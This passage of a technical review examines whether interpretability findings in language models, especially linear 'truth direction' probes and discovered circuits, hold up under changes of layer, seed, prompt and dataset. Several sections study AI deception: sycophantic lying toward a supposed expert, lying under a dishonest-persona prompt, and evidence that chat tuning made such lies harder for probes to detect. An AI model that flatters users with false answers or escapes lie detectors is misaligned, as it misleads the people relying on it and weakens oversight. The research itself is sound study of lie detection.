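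3. They fitted a vector $w$ that turns the activations $h$ into a probability that the statement is true.
4. They scored the test statements, then repeated the procedure at every layer.

The formula in the third step is

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot(h-\mu)}}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the activations over the training statements. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Poulis and colleagues mainly studied, $h$ and $w$ each contain 4,096 numbers. This is a linear probe, and $w$ is the "truth direction": the further the activations lie along it, the more confident the probe is that the statement is true.

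Researchers often report a probe's AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value near 0 means the probe separates the two groups well but gives the false statements higher scores.

Researchers usually take a high probe score to show that the network encodes the property. But the probe is a trained classifier, so it might have learned the task from the labelled examples. It might also be detecting another property that correlates with the labels.

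### Control tasks and selectivity

If the activations preserve the input, a large enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much this matters. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 part-of-speech tags, so that "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising each word's label. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

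They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an older language model, using about 40,000 training sentences. They tried a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, along with a random version of that task.

| Task and probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
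| Part of speech, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

Hidden units are intermediate values that let a probe learn more complicated rules. On parts of speech, the probe with 1,000 hidden units was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe, but it also memorised most of the random labels, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. On the dependency task, the larger probe was 3.3 points more accurate than a bilinear probe, which is a simple probe that compares pairs of words. It is hard to say how much of that gain reflects syntax in the activations, because the larger probe did even better on random labels.

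Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one seems to represent parts of speech best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to identify, which helps a probe memorise.

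### Untrained networks as a baseline

Researchers who use control tasks assume that the activations contain nothing about random labels, so any success must come from the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this assumption in *Probing via Prompting*, using the 2019 language model GPT-2 and a copy with randomly reset weights. Control accuracy was lower on the reset copy, at 35.76 percent instead of 48.75 for a linear probe and 45.71 percent instead of 69.58 for a larger one. It should have been about the same on both models if only the probe mattered.

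Pretraining had evidently made the random labels easier to learn, probably because it made words easier to identify from the activations. Low selectivity can therefore result from a network representing word identity clearly, as well as from a probe being good at memorising.

The untrained copy provides another baseline. On the real part-of-speech task, the larger probe scored 94.01 percent on the trained network and 47.89 percent on the untrained one. Always guessing the most common tag would score 12.58 percent. The probe beats guessing even on the untrained network because random weights still produce different activations for different words, and many words nearly always have the same part of speech.

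The two baselines can rank probes differently. Besides two classifier probes, Li, Cotterell and Sachan trained a sequence of artificial tokens, placed before the sentence, so that GPT-2 itself produced the tag. This method was the worst of the three by selectivity, at 19.8 points, compared with 24.4 for the larger probe and 40.8 for the linear one. But it was the best by the untrained-network baseline, because it scored only 13.14 percent on that network, barely better than guessing.

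*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper argues that similar artifacts are common in AI research, because probing and several other methods, including some causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives. It also raises the question of whether the evidence could, in principle, single out one explanation. Resampling the input data, the usual way to check an explanation's stability, would not answer that question.

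The best-known probing claim about truth passes the untrained-network test. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. The probes' AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with random weights, and all were 1.0 with the trained weights. The probes therefore did not create the distinction between true and false statements by themselves, but they could have been detecting something other than truth that the network had learned, such as which words tend to occur together.

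### The single truth direction

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark argued that language models represent the truth of simple factual statements along a single direction, $w$. Their simplest probe computes this direction by subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. Poulis and colleagues describe these truth directions as working across topics and sentence structures, but note that the study covered only factual statements, at particular layers, without instructions to the model. In the PCS framework, $w$ is the stability target, and possible perturbations include using other kinds of statements, probing other layers and adding instructions.

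Negation was an early problem for truth probes. Levinstein and Herrmann reported in 2024 that probes an earlier team had trained on ordinary statements failed on negated versions of those statements. A direction that represents truth should group "Paris is not in France" with the false statements.

Bao and colleagues suspected that such failures came from the networks rather than the probes. They trained four types of probe on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on the same facts in negated form. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on five for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and on all six for its instruction-tuned version. For the more capable models, the type of probe made little difference.

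These results suggest that more capable models represent truth more consistently. However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so "six out of six" could still mean fairly poor performance. Probes trained on simple statements also passed this test on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", though they did better with "and" on three of the topics.

### Layers, instructions and difficulty

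Poulis and colleagues studied four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and found that some failures with negation come from probing the wrong layer. In the 32-layer Llama model, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind from layer 4 onwards. But from layers 4 to 10, its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, because it consistently classified true negated statements as false and false ones as true. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of statement.

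One explanation is that the early probes respond to whether the city and country belong together, which would give the right answer for affirmative statements and the wrong answer for negated ones. The measurements fit this explanation. At layer 7, a direction that reverses with negation explained about 38 percent of the variation related to truth, while a direction that ignores negation explained about 10 percent. At layer 12 each explained about 33 percent, and in later layers the direction that ignores negation dominated.

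In 2024, Bürger and colleagues proposed that truth occupies a two-dimensional space made up of these two directions. Their analysis of this model used layer 12, so they may have captured an intermediate stage of the processing rather than its result. Bao and colleagues also used layer 12 for the base version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so some of that version's failures with negation might have disappeared at a later layer.

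The prompt also changed the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues compared activations for a bare statement with activations for the same statement after the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the truth directions found with and without the question were almost perpendicular at some layers. Probes trained on bare statements also lost accuracy when tested on statements that followed the question, especially on tasks involving counting. But directions found with differently worded instructions were very similar.

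Adding an instruction to the prompt sometimes made probes generalize better. A probe trained on two-operation sums without an instruction transferred poorly to simple facts about cities, but when the prompt asked about correctness, the average AUROC was 0.96. A study that omits instructions could therefore underestimate how much factual and arithmetic truth have in common.

Differences in difficulty were harder to overcome. One task was to judge whether exactly two of five listed cities are in a given country. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. Some information about the truth of the harder statements was therefore present, but the first probe's direction didn't capture it. Probes for arithmetic also did worse with each added operation.

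Longer lists make longer statements, so difficulty and length are hard to separate. Poulis and colleagues also didn't check whether the models could answer the questions. If a model can't work out a sum with three operations, a probe's failure is better evidence about the model's arithmetic than about how it represents truth.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe trained only on true and false statements has to place every other statement on a scale from false to true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They tested 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. The standard probes often confidently classified the statements about invented things as true or false, even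 when given a procedure for abstaining.

They then built a probe with three parts, each of which separates one class of statement (true, false or neither) from the other two. It searches all the tokens of a statement for the relevant signal instead of relying on the last token. This probe transferred best between the three subjects.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad concluded that a single axis isn't enough to represent truth and falsehood. If it were, the "true" and "false" directions should point in opposite directions. They tested this with the effective rank, which is near 1 if two directions lie on one line and 2 if they are perpendicular. The average was 1.93 for their probe and 1.73 for a simpler three-way probe.

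That conclusion is right for all three classes, but it doesn't refute the original claim about two. Suppose the average activations for true, false and invented statements form an equilateral triangle. The directions to "true" and to "false", each drawn from the midpoint of the other two averages, are then 120 degrees apart, yet a single line can still separate true from false perfectly. Their effective rank, under the common entropy-based definition, is also about 1.93. The result could mean that truth lies on one axis and familiarity on another.

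Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested whether the directions affect what the models write. They moved the activations along each direction and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct ending than the probability of a random ending. On a standardised scale, the effect was 0.155 for the simple difference between averages and 0.439 for their own probe. Bürger and colleagues' probe reached 0.411 but transferred poorly between subjects, so a direction can influence the output without being a general measure of truth.

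Another way to test a truth probe is to change its training labels. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, retrained truth probes after relabelling some of the "neither" statements as true, then counted how many real facts the probes no longer classified as true. Across 21 models, relabelling statements about invented entities generally caused more disruption than relabelling familiar fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". This also suggests that familiarity confounds what truth probes measure.

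### Different kinds of truth and lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested how well a probe trained on one kind of truth works on another. They mainly used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one of the five worked well on the others.

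Two further datasets were much harder:

- For sycophantic lying, they first asked the model a science question without context. They asked again after a supposed expert had stated a preferred answer, and looked for cases where the model switched to that answer. They paired each case with one that had the same question and the same expert but a different preferred answer, and where the model kept its original view.
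- For expectation-inverted lying, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then broke the instruction, and Ying and colleagues counted it as the lie.

Probes trained on the five ordinary kinds of truth had AUROCs of about 0.55 on these two. The second result fits neither a probe that responded only to literal truth, which should have scored near 0, nor one that responded to whether the model was doing as asked, which should have scored near 1.

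Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the datasets together, and it performed about as well as the best specialised probe on each. They conclude that both general and specialised truth directions exist, and that training on one dataset finds a mixture of them. In support of this, they removed the directions that worked on every dataset and could still find others that worked on only one.

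The joint probe shows that a single direction can separate honest from dishonest cases in all these datasets, but it is weaker evidence that the network has one general representation of truth. Activations in this model have 8,192 dimensions, and as Ying and colleagues acknowledge, a direction that works on every dataset could be a weighted sum of several specialised ones. When they moved the activations of a smaller Llama model along specialised directions, the model generally favoured correct answers slightly more, but it favoured them slightly less when they used the general direction.

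They also challenge a common measure of whether two probes agree. The ordinary cosine similarity compares the angle between $w_A$ and $w_B$ and treats every dimension alike, although activations hardly vary along most of them. Their alternative uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

$$\frac{w_A^{\top}\,\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\,\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\,\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

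This measure is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same test data. It explained 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary measure. The improvement is unsurprising, since two probes that give similar scores should have similar accuracy. But it means the nearly perpendicular directions that Poulis and colleagues found with different prompts may make the probes seem more different than they are. The loss of accuracy when they moved a probe from one prompt to the other is better evidence of a difference.

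Post-training seems to have made sycophantic lying harder for probes to detect. Probes trained on four of the ordinary kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.62 in the chat version. A lie detector validated on a base model could therefore miss more of these lies in the chat model.

A fairly modest version of the truth-direction claim survives. In capable models, at suitable layers, one linear direction separates true simple statements from false ones across many topics, including when the statements are negated. Researchers can also find a direction that covers several kinds of lying if they have labelled examples of each. There is little support for the stronger claim that a direction learned from simple facts will detect falsehood in harder problems, under other instructions or in answers that flatter the user.

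### Picking the best layer after seeing the scores

Researchers commonly test a probe at every layer and report the highest score. That score tends to be too high, because picking the best of many noisy results favors lucky ones. They can avoid this bias by choosing the layer using some of the data and measuring accuracy on the rest.

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, measured how much a probe's accuracy depends on the way its layer is chosen. They trained probes to recover facts about spelling, such as the last letter of a word, from 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They divided the examples into three parts and kept each word within a single part, so that no probe could succeed by memorising the test words. For each part, they chose the layer using the other two. Picking the layer with the best final score instead raised accuracy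 by only 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the task, and the increase wasn't larger in deeper models.

This is reassuring for similar studies, but Acharya and colleagues had 800 examples per task and only 12 layers to choose from. At 70 percent accuracy, the standard error from sampling 800 independent examples is about 1.6 points. With 48 examples it is 6.6 points, and the score of the best of many layers could easily be too high by much more than 1.9 points. The choice of layer can also matter when it raises the score only slightly. In Poulis and colleagues' study, early and middle layers gave nearly the same accuracy on affirmative statements but opposite answers on negated ones.

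The baseline mattered more in Acharya and colleagues' study. When the prompt didn't ask about a word's last letter, a probe at the end of the sentence seemed to recover some information about that letter, compared with always guessing the most common answer. That apparent information almost entirely disappeared when they compared the probe with simple predictors that used only the word's length and the set of letters in it.

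### Changing the probe's seed

Training a probe can also involve a random seed. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, studied sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave", where John would leave, and "John told Mary to leave", where Mary would. They trained probes to identify this person from a model's activations, using 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German. For each of seven models, they picked the best layer and combination of tokens, then compared three probe seeds.

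Across three seeds, probe accuracy on the base version of Google's Gemma-4 E4B was 0.604, 0.479 and 0.625 (29, 23 and 30 of 48 sentences), although the network, layer and sentences stayed the same. The second result alone would suggest that the activations contain nothing useful, while either of the others would suggest that they contain a little. Accuracy varied less for the other models. Qwen3-14B scored 1.000, 0.979 and 0.979, and one Llama model scored 0.625 all three times.

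The probes had thousands of weights and only 47 training sentences at a time, so many different solutions could fit the data equally well, as with the underspecified networks that D'Amour and colleagues studied. Lu and colleagues also stopped training after a fixed number of passes and didn't penalize large weights. With such a penalty, a linear probe of this kind has a single best solution, and a probe trained until it reaches that solution shouldn't depend on the seed.

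Agreement between seeds didn't guarantee that a probe had found the grammatical relation. The smallest base Qwen3 model scored 0.938, 0.938 and 0.896 across three seeds. But when Lu and colleagues tested probes on verbs missing from their training sentences, accuracy on sentences like the one with "promised" fell sharply in all six smaller models. Those probes had largely learned which person goes with which verb. In Qwen3-14B, the accuracy of one version of the probe fell only from 0.958 to 0.944, which is much better evidence that the activations encode the grammatical relation.

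Seeds can also affect claims about when a network learns something. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, probed a one-billion-parameter model throughout early pretraining. One probe had to distinguish sentences whose moral meaning depends on context, such as giving the last loaf of bread to a hungry stranger or to a wealthy one. Across four seeds, it first succeeded between steps 4,000 and 7,000, at step 5,000 on average. A probe for syntax succeeded at step 6,000, so using a single seed could have reversed the apparent order of the two.

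Reblitz-Richardson also shows that accuracy can hide differences between networks. Probes on three networks, each trained further on a different collection of text, reached peak accuracies of 0.74 or 0.75. But when Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations, probes on the network trained on blunt moral statements, such as "Stealing is wrong", failed at lower noise levels than the others. Comparing this tolerance across layers requires care because later layers have larger activations, which the same amount of noise disturbs less. Most of the later layers' apparent robustness disappeared once the noise was scaled to the size of the activations.

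### Choosing the dataset

When a probe fails on a new dataset, the writing style, the subject and the way people wrote the wrong answers may all have changed. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, separated these changes for medical questions. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set based on American medical licensing exams, and paired each with a right and a wrong answer. A language model rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's description, a clinical note and casual internet language.

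They trained probes on the textbook versions, using four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC on new textbook questions was 0.775. As a check, they also trained a probe on shuffled labels, and it scored 0.488. Each change lowered the AUROC by a different amount:

| Change | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Other medical specialties | 0.031 |
| Other writing styles | 0.095 |
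| Questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| Questions from MedMCQA, an Indian exam set | 0.21 |

Question format doesn't explain the large fall on MedMCQA. When Mishra and colleagues had 100 of its questions rewritten in the style of MedQA with the same answers, the AUROC was 0.559, compared with 0.561 for the originals. They suspect the cause is how the exam's writers wrote the wrong answers, but they inferred this by ruling out other causes and didn't test it directly. A probe trained on MedMCQA also transferred poorly to MedQA, with an AUROC of only 0.607.

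Training on a mixture of all four styles recovered an average of 0.061 on the three unfamiliar ones. This resembles Ying and colleagues' finding that a probe trained on every kind of lie can detect them all. Both methods require examples of the variation in advance, which researchers may not have for a new kind of error.

The estimated effect of style also depends on how Mishra and colleagues chose the layer. In the main analysis, they used test scores to pick the best layer separately for each model and style. For the other exams, they kept the layer that had worked best on the textbook questions. Under three different rules for choosing the layer, the average fall due to style ranged from 0.080 to 0.160. All three values are smaller than the fall of 0.21 for MedMCQA, so that comparison is stable. But the fall for MMLU was 0.12, which is within the range, so whether a new writing style causes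 a larger fall than MMLU depends on the rule.

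## Does stability make a claim true, or instability make it false?

Nearly every claim examined so far changed under some perturbations and held up under others. What this means for a claim depends on why stability should matter in the first place. Yu and Kumbier call stability "a prerequisite for knowledge" and relate it to reproducibility, which the statistician Ronald Fisher and the philosopher Karl Popper considered necessary for establishing a scientific result. The argument behind this has three premises:

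1. A general claim covers cases that nobody has examined. "Recipe A beats recipe B" is about the next training run as well as the ones a laboratory has finished.
2. Appropriate perturbations stand in for those cases. A new seed or a new sample of text gives a result that the laboratory could just as easily have got the first time.
3. If a result changes across appropriate perturbations, it doesn't support the general claim.

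If these premises are true, they imply that a general claim needs stable evidence, but not that a stable claim is true. Suppose the laboratory draws ten of the appropriate perturbations at random, and recipe A wins every time. At the usual 95 percent confidence, A could still lose in up to 26 percent of all cases, since $0.74^{10}$ is about 0.05. It would take about 60 wins in a row to bring that limit down to 5 percent. Researchers rarely choose perturbations at random, so the real uncertainty is usually larger.

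### Claims that need only one case

The third premise applies only to general claims, and even among those, the effect of one contrary result varies:

| Claim | Effect of one sound training run in which A loses |
|---|---|
| A beats B in every training run | The claim is false |
| A beats B on average | The estimated lead shrinks |
| A can beat B | None, if A has won at least once |

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in practice by studying small sets of attention heads in language models. To test a set, they ran a model on one prompt but replaced those heads' outputs with their outputs from a second prompt that had a different answer. The set counted as sufficient if the model then preferred the second prompt's answer more than, say, 90 percent of the time.

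The claim that some set of at most three heads suffices is true if even one such set exists. In seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues established 220 of 223 such claims at a 5 percent error level, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The claim that no pair of heads suffices must hold for every pair, and the models had between 56,280 and 165,600 pairs. Each claim of this second kind took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions.

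A claim about a single case still needs sound evidence. When researchers test many sets on the same 100 prompts and report the best score, a set can pass the threshold by luck. In He and colleagues' simulations, when a claim was false by half a percentage point, this method accepted it 38 percent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 percent of the time with 2,000.

A claim can also be true of one network but not of others. The original GPT-2 small needed three attention heads for a task about names, while five networks of the same design, trained from different seeds with another recipe, needed two. At a stricter threshold, the five differed from one another. The claim "this network can do the task with two heads" could remain true of that network even if the next training run produces one that needs three.

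### Errors that every perturbation shares

A result can be stable because it is right, or because every version of the analysis contains the same mistake. Suppose the result under perturbation $i$ is

$$r_i = \theta + b + e_i$$

where $\theta$ is the true value, $b$ is an error common to all the versions, and $e_i$ is an error that differs between them. The spread of the results depends only on $e_i$, so $b$ can be any size without making the results less stable.

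The original Chinchilla fit shows that a stable result can be wrong. Its exponent looked stable across random subsets of the data only because the fitting software stopped too early every time. Changing the data hid this error, which was discovered by comparing the result with other methods. The bias in parabola fits can also leave an exponent looking perfectly stable.

The second premise is therefore true only within limits. Perturbations represent only the unexamined cases that differ in ways the analyst thought to vary. Agreement between two methods with different weaknesses is usually better evidence than agreement among a hundred repetitions of one method.

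### Choosing perturbations to save or sink a claim

The second premise also depends on what counts as "appropriate". A laboratory that hopes recipe A will win could change only the seed, keep a learning rate that suits A, and call this a stability analysis. A critic could use the same term for a test that adds a learning rate at which A's training collapses.

Yu and Kumbier reply that ordinary statistics is subjective in the same way, since a confidence interval has little objective meaning if nobody can justify the probability model behind it. In their view, the trust a result deserves depends on how well the analyst has justified the perturbations.

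This is a good reply to someone who would rather rely on confidence intervals alone. But two competent teams could publish their reasons and still disagree about whether a learning rate is typical.

Yu and Kumbier also warn that after a claim fails the test, researchers may look for a different, stable target. If they try enough targets, some will look stable by luck. Held-out data can reduce this risk. Narrowing "A is better than B" to "A is better at low learning rates" is honest, but the laboratory should test the narrower claim on new training runs.

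It also helps to know which decisions cause the variation. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, including Yu, 2026) proposes a method for this called DECIDE. DECIDE compares analyses that differ in only one decision, measures the spread of their results, and summarises that spread over all combinations of the other decisions.

In the invented comparison of recipes A and B, switching the scoring rule changes A's lead by 1.1 points on average once the failed run is left out. Switching the seed gives an average range of about 1.4 points, which is larger partly because a range over three seeds tends to be wider than a range over two rules. An analyst couldn't tell from a measure of spread alone that the scoring rule is the more serious problem. It is more serious because the laboratory can average over seeds but has to choose a rule.

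There is also a case for running fewer analyses. Rewolinski and colleagues describe a study by Aczel and colleagues in which analysts independently reanalysed 100 published findings in social science. Only 34 percent of the reanalyses closely matched the original result, and 26 percent found no effect or the opposite one. Such disagreement could mean the findings are fragile, or that some analysts made poor choices. Disagreement within a very large multiverse is ambiguous in the same way, because nobody has thought carefully about most of its pipelines, and weak ones count as much as strong ones. Rewolinski and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that a smaller set of analyses grounded in theory often gives clearer insights.

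That advice suits neural networks, where each extra analysis may require another training run. But researchers can more easily pick a short list that favours their own claim, so they have more reason to publish the list before they see the results.

### How much discovered circuits vary

Circuits are a difficult case for the whole argument. A circuit is a small set of a network's parts that researchers believe carries out a particular behaviour. Researchers usually look for one as follows:

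1. They run the network on a prompt such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to", and record how strongly it favours the right answer, "Anna".
2. They run it again on an altered prompt that removes or changes the clue.
3. They repeat the first run, but give one connection inside the network the value it had in the second. The change in the output is that connection's score.
4. They average the scores over many prompts and keep the connections that matter most.

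For a prompt $x$, the score in the third step is

$$S = Y(x, m') - Y(x, m)$$

where $Y$ measures how strongly the network favours the right answer, $m$ is the connection's normal value and $m'$ is its value on the altered prompt.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) repeated this search many times on GPT-2 small and two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in at least one. When they resampled the prompts 100 times, the average overlap was 0.56, which is equivalent to two circuits of 100 connections each sharing about 72. The average was about 0.8 when they used new prompts from the same generator or paraphrased prompts.

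Most of their searches used fast approximations of the score, which add noise. But even when they calculated the scores exactly, the standard deviation of a connection's score across prompts was often close to half its average, so a connection's importance does depend on the prompt.

Changing the settings had a much larger effect. In one task, the network had to continue a sentence with a year later than the one already mentioned. Two ways of combining the scores and choosing the replacement values gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections, with only 3 in common. Each circuit gave the same answer as the full network on about 80 percent of prompts. This is good evidence that the search doesn't identify a single list of connections.

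The lowest overlap, 0.07, is less informative because it came from the task about names, where the circuits disagreed with the full network on at least 69 percent of prompts. Prediction screening would probably have removed these circuits, and it isn't surprising that poor explanations differ from one another.

Méloux and colleagues caution that instability doesn't prove that several circuits are equally correct, since some of it may come from noise that better methods could reduce. They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8.

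All of those circuits came from networks that were already trained. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) asked whether the same attention heads appear when a network is retrained with a different random seed. They trained 26 kinds of small language model, with 50 seeds for most kinds and 5 for the largest. They then matched each head in one network to the head with the most similar attention patterns in the same layer of another network, scoring similarity on a scale where 1 means identical.

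In a typical eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. Attention weights can't be negative, so even unrelated heads have some similarity on this measure, and choosing the best match raises the score further. A score of 0.70 therefore doesn't mean that 70 percent of the heads reappeared. The combined activations that pass from layer to layer were more stable than the heads, although Bali and colleagues used a different measure for them. Training with a version of the optimizer that keeps the weights smaller made heads in the deeper models more stable and hardly changed how well those models predicted text.

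### Several explanations that all fit

Some of this variation might remain even with unlimited data. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough to examine completely. It had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

The researchers tried every part of the network that could work alone and found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. They then searched for ways to read the units as logic gates. For instance, the network could be checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could be checking separately for each case where only one input is 1. The circuits had about 536 valid readings each on average, for a total of roughly 45,500 explanations, most of them incompatible with each other.

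We can't use stability to decide which of these explanations is true. A search program that always returned the same one would be perfectly stable, but that wouldn't be a reason to believe that explanation over the others. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem either, because one extra unit doesn't make an explanation false.

The experiment proves that more than one explanation can be accurate and match the activations exactly. It is weaker evidence about language models. Networks that had to compute several logic functions at once had fewer valid explanations, though the decline levelled off at about four functions, and a language model must compute far more than that. But larger networks trained on one function had more valid explanations.

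Méloux and colleagues also ask whether uniqueness matters. If a researcher only wants to predict or control a network, two explanations that both allow this may be equally good. But if the researcher wants to learn which computation the network performs, the two can't both be right.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same behaviour. A third study later found both partly correct, but the first two couldn't be compared directly because their methods differed. The disagreement was a good reason to doubt that either account was completely right, but it didn't make either one entirely false.

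### Different circuits that work alike

Two circuits with different connections may also carry out the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this with a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). The network reads a sequence such as "A B C D", then some unrelated words, then "A B C", and has to continue with "D". They built five sets of prompts, four using words from different frequency bands, from rare to common, and one using a mix. They searched for a circuit three times per set in each of five Pythia models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and found 75 circuits in total.

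In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.37, and two searches on the same band had an overlap of only 0.39. Most of the apparent difference between circuits for rare and common words therefore came from repeating the search.

Makou and colleagues then checked whether the connections found for only one band mattered specifically to that band. They started with the connections common to all five bands, added those found for one band alone, and tested the result on every band. On average, the added connections improved accuracy on the other bands by 81 to 97 percent as much as on the band they came from. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most of the bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

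A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small networks to copy after one cue and answer from memory after another. They removed parts of six of these networks and confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. The same search and transfer tests detected this difference.

The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with the rarer words scored 92.1 percent on the more common ones, but circuits found with the more common words scored only 71.7 percent on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the connections in the common-word circuits. They also didn't examine individual word positions or features within a component, where real specialisation could exist.

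Many studies keep every outgoing connection from a selected part of the network, not just the connections the search picked. Doing so raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, which made incomplete circuits look much better than they were.

So the list of connections is unstable, but the computation seems fairly stable. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that an explanation can hold at a higher level while the individual components change. This is a reasonable way to defend a claim, but the claim can become too abstract. "Some part of the network copies the earlier word" would hold under almost any perturbation because it rules out so little. The more abstract claim should still make predictions that could fail, as the claim about copying did when Makou and colleagues moved connections between bands.

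### When the variation is the finding

Sometimes differences between examples shouldn't be averaged away. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that a network may solve one task in several ways, and that averaging scores over all the examples can combine those ways into a single circuit. Its method sorts the examples into clusters and finds a circuit for each.

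In one case with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a circuit found on problems with three operands (the values a problem combines) also worked on problems with two, but the two-operand circuit worked only on two-operand problems. In another case, neither circuit worked on the other's examples. Circuits found on random groups of examples showed less separation. A researcher who insisted on one stable circuit for the whole task would have missed these differences.

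Whether a model learns a skill can depend on its random seed. In that case, "this model size learns the skill" is an unstable claim, but "about 60 percent of training runs at this size learn it" could be stable and more informative. Variation becomes a finding once researchers can describe its pattern and reproduce that pattern in new data, but until then it might only be noise.

### Consensus and certified circuits

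Two recent methods try to make the circuits themselves more stable. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) keeps only the connections that survive all of several thresholds. In the main example, three thresholds gave circuits of 625, 6,917 and 25,478 connections. The consensus circuit was the same as the smallest of these, so the other two thresholds added no information about which connections to keep.

A separate test found that restoring activations at points in the consensus circuit helped a damaged network more than restoring them at comparable points elsewhere. This is evidence from intervention, rather than from agreement, that those points matter. Parekh says that the stability score doesn't measure causal correctness.

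*Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats a circuit search on random subsets of the examples and keeps only the parts whose inclusion provably wouldn't change if someone edited a limited number of examples. The resulting circuits were up to 56 percent more accurate than those from ordinary searches and had up to 80 percent fewer parts. This suggests that removing unstable parts can also remove useless ones. But the guarantee covers only those limited edits to one dataset, as *Certified Circuits* acknowledges. It doesn't cover a new kind of prompt, and the method would also certify a mistake that every search shared.

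### Should stability come first?

A model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly stable and almost useless. This is a good reason to discard models that predict badly before measuring stability, as PCS inference does. Yu and Kumbier nevertheless call stability "the paramount consideration" in the whole workflow. The two positions are compatible because stability also applies to how a question is worded and how data are cleaned, and there may not yet be a model to make predictions at those stages.

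Prediction and stability also overlap. Yu and Kumbier point out that testing a model on held-out data is itself a stability analysis, in which the perturbation is the split between training and test data. This perturbation is mild if both sets come from the same source. For example, D'Amour and colleagues' 50 image networks performed equally well on ordinary held-out photographs but quite differently on pixelated ones.

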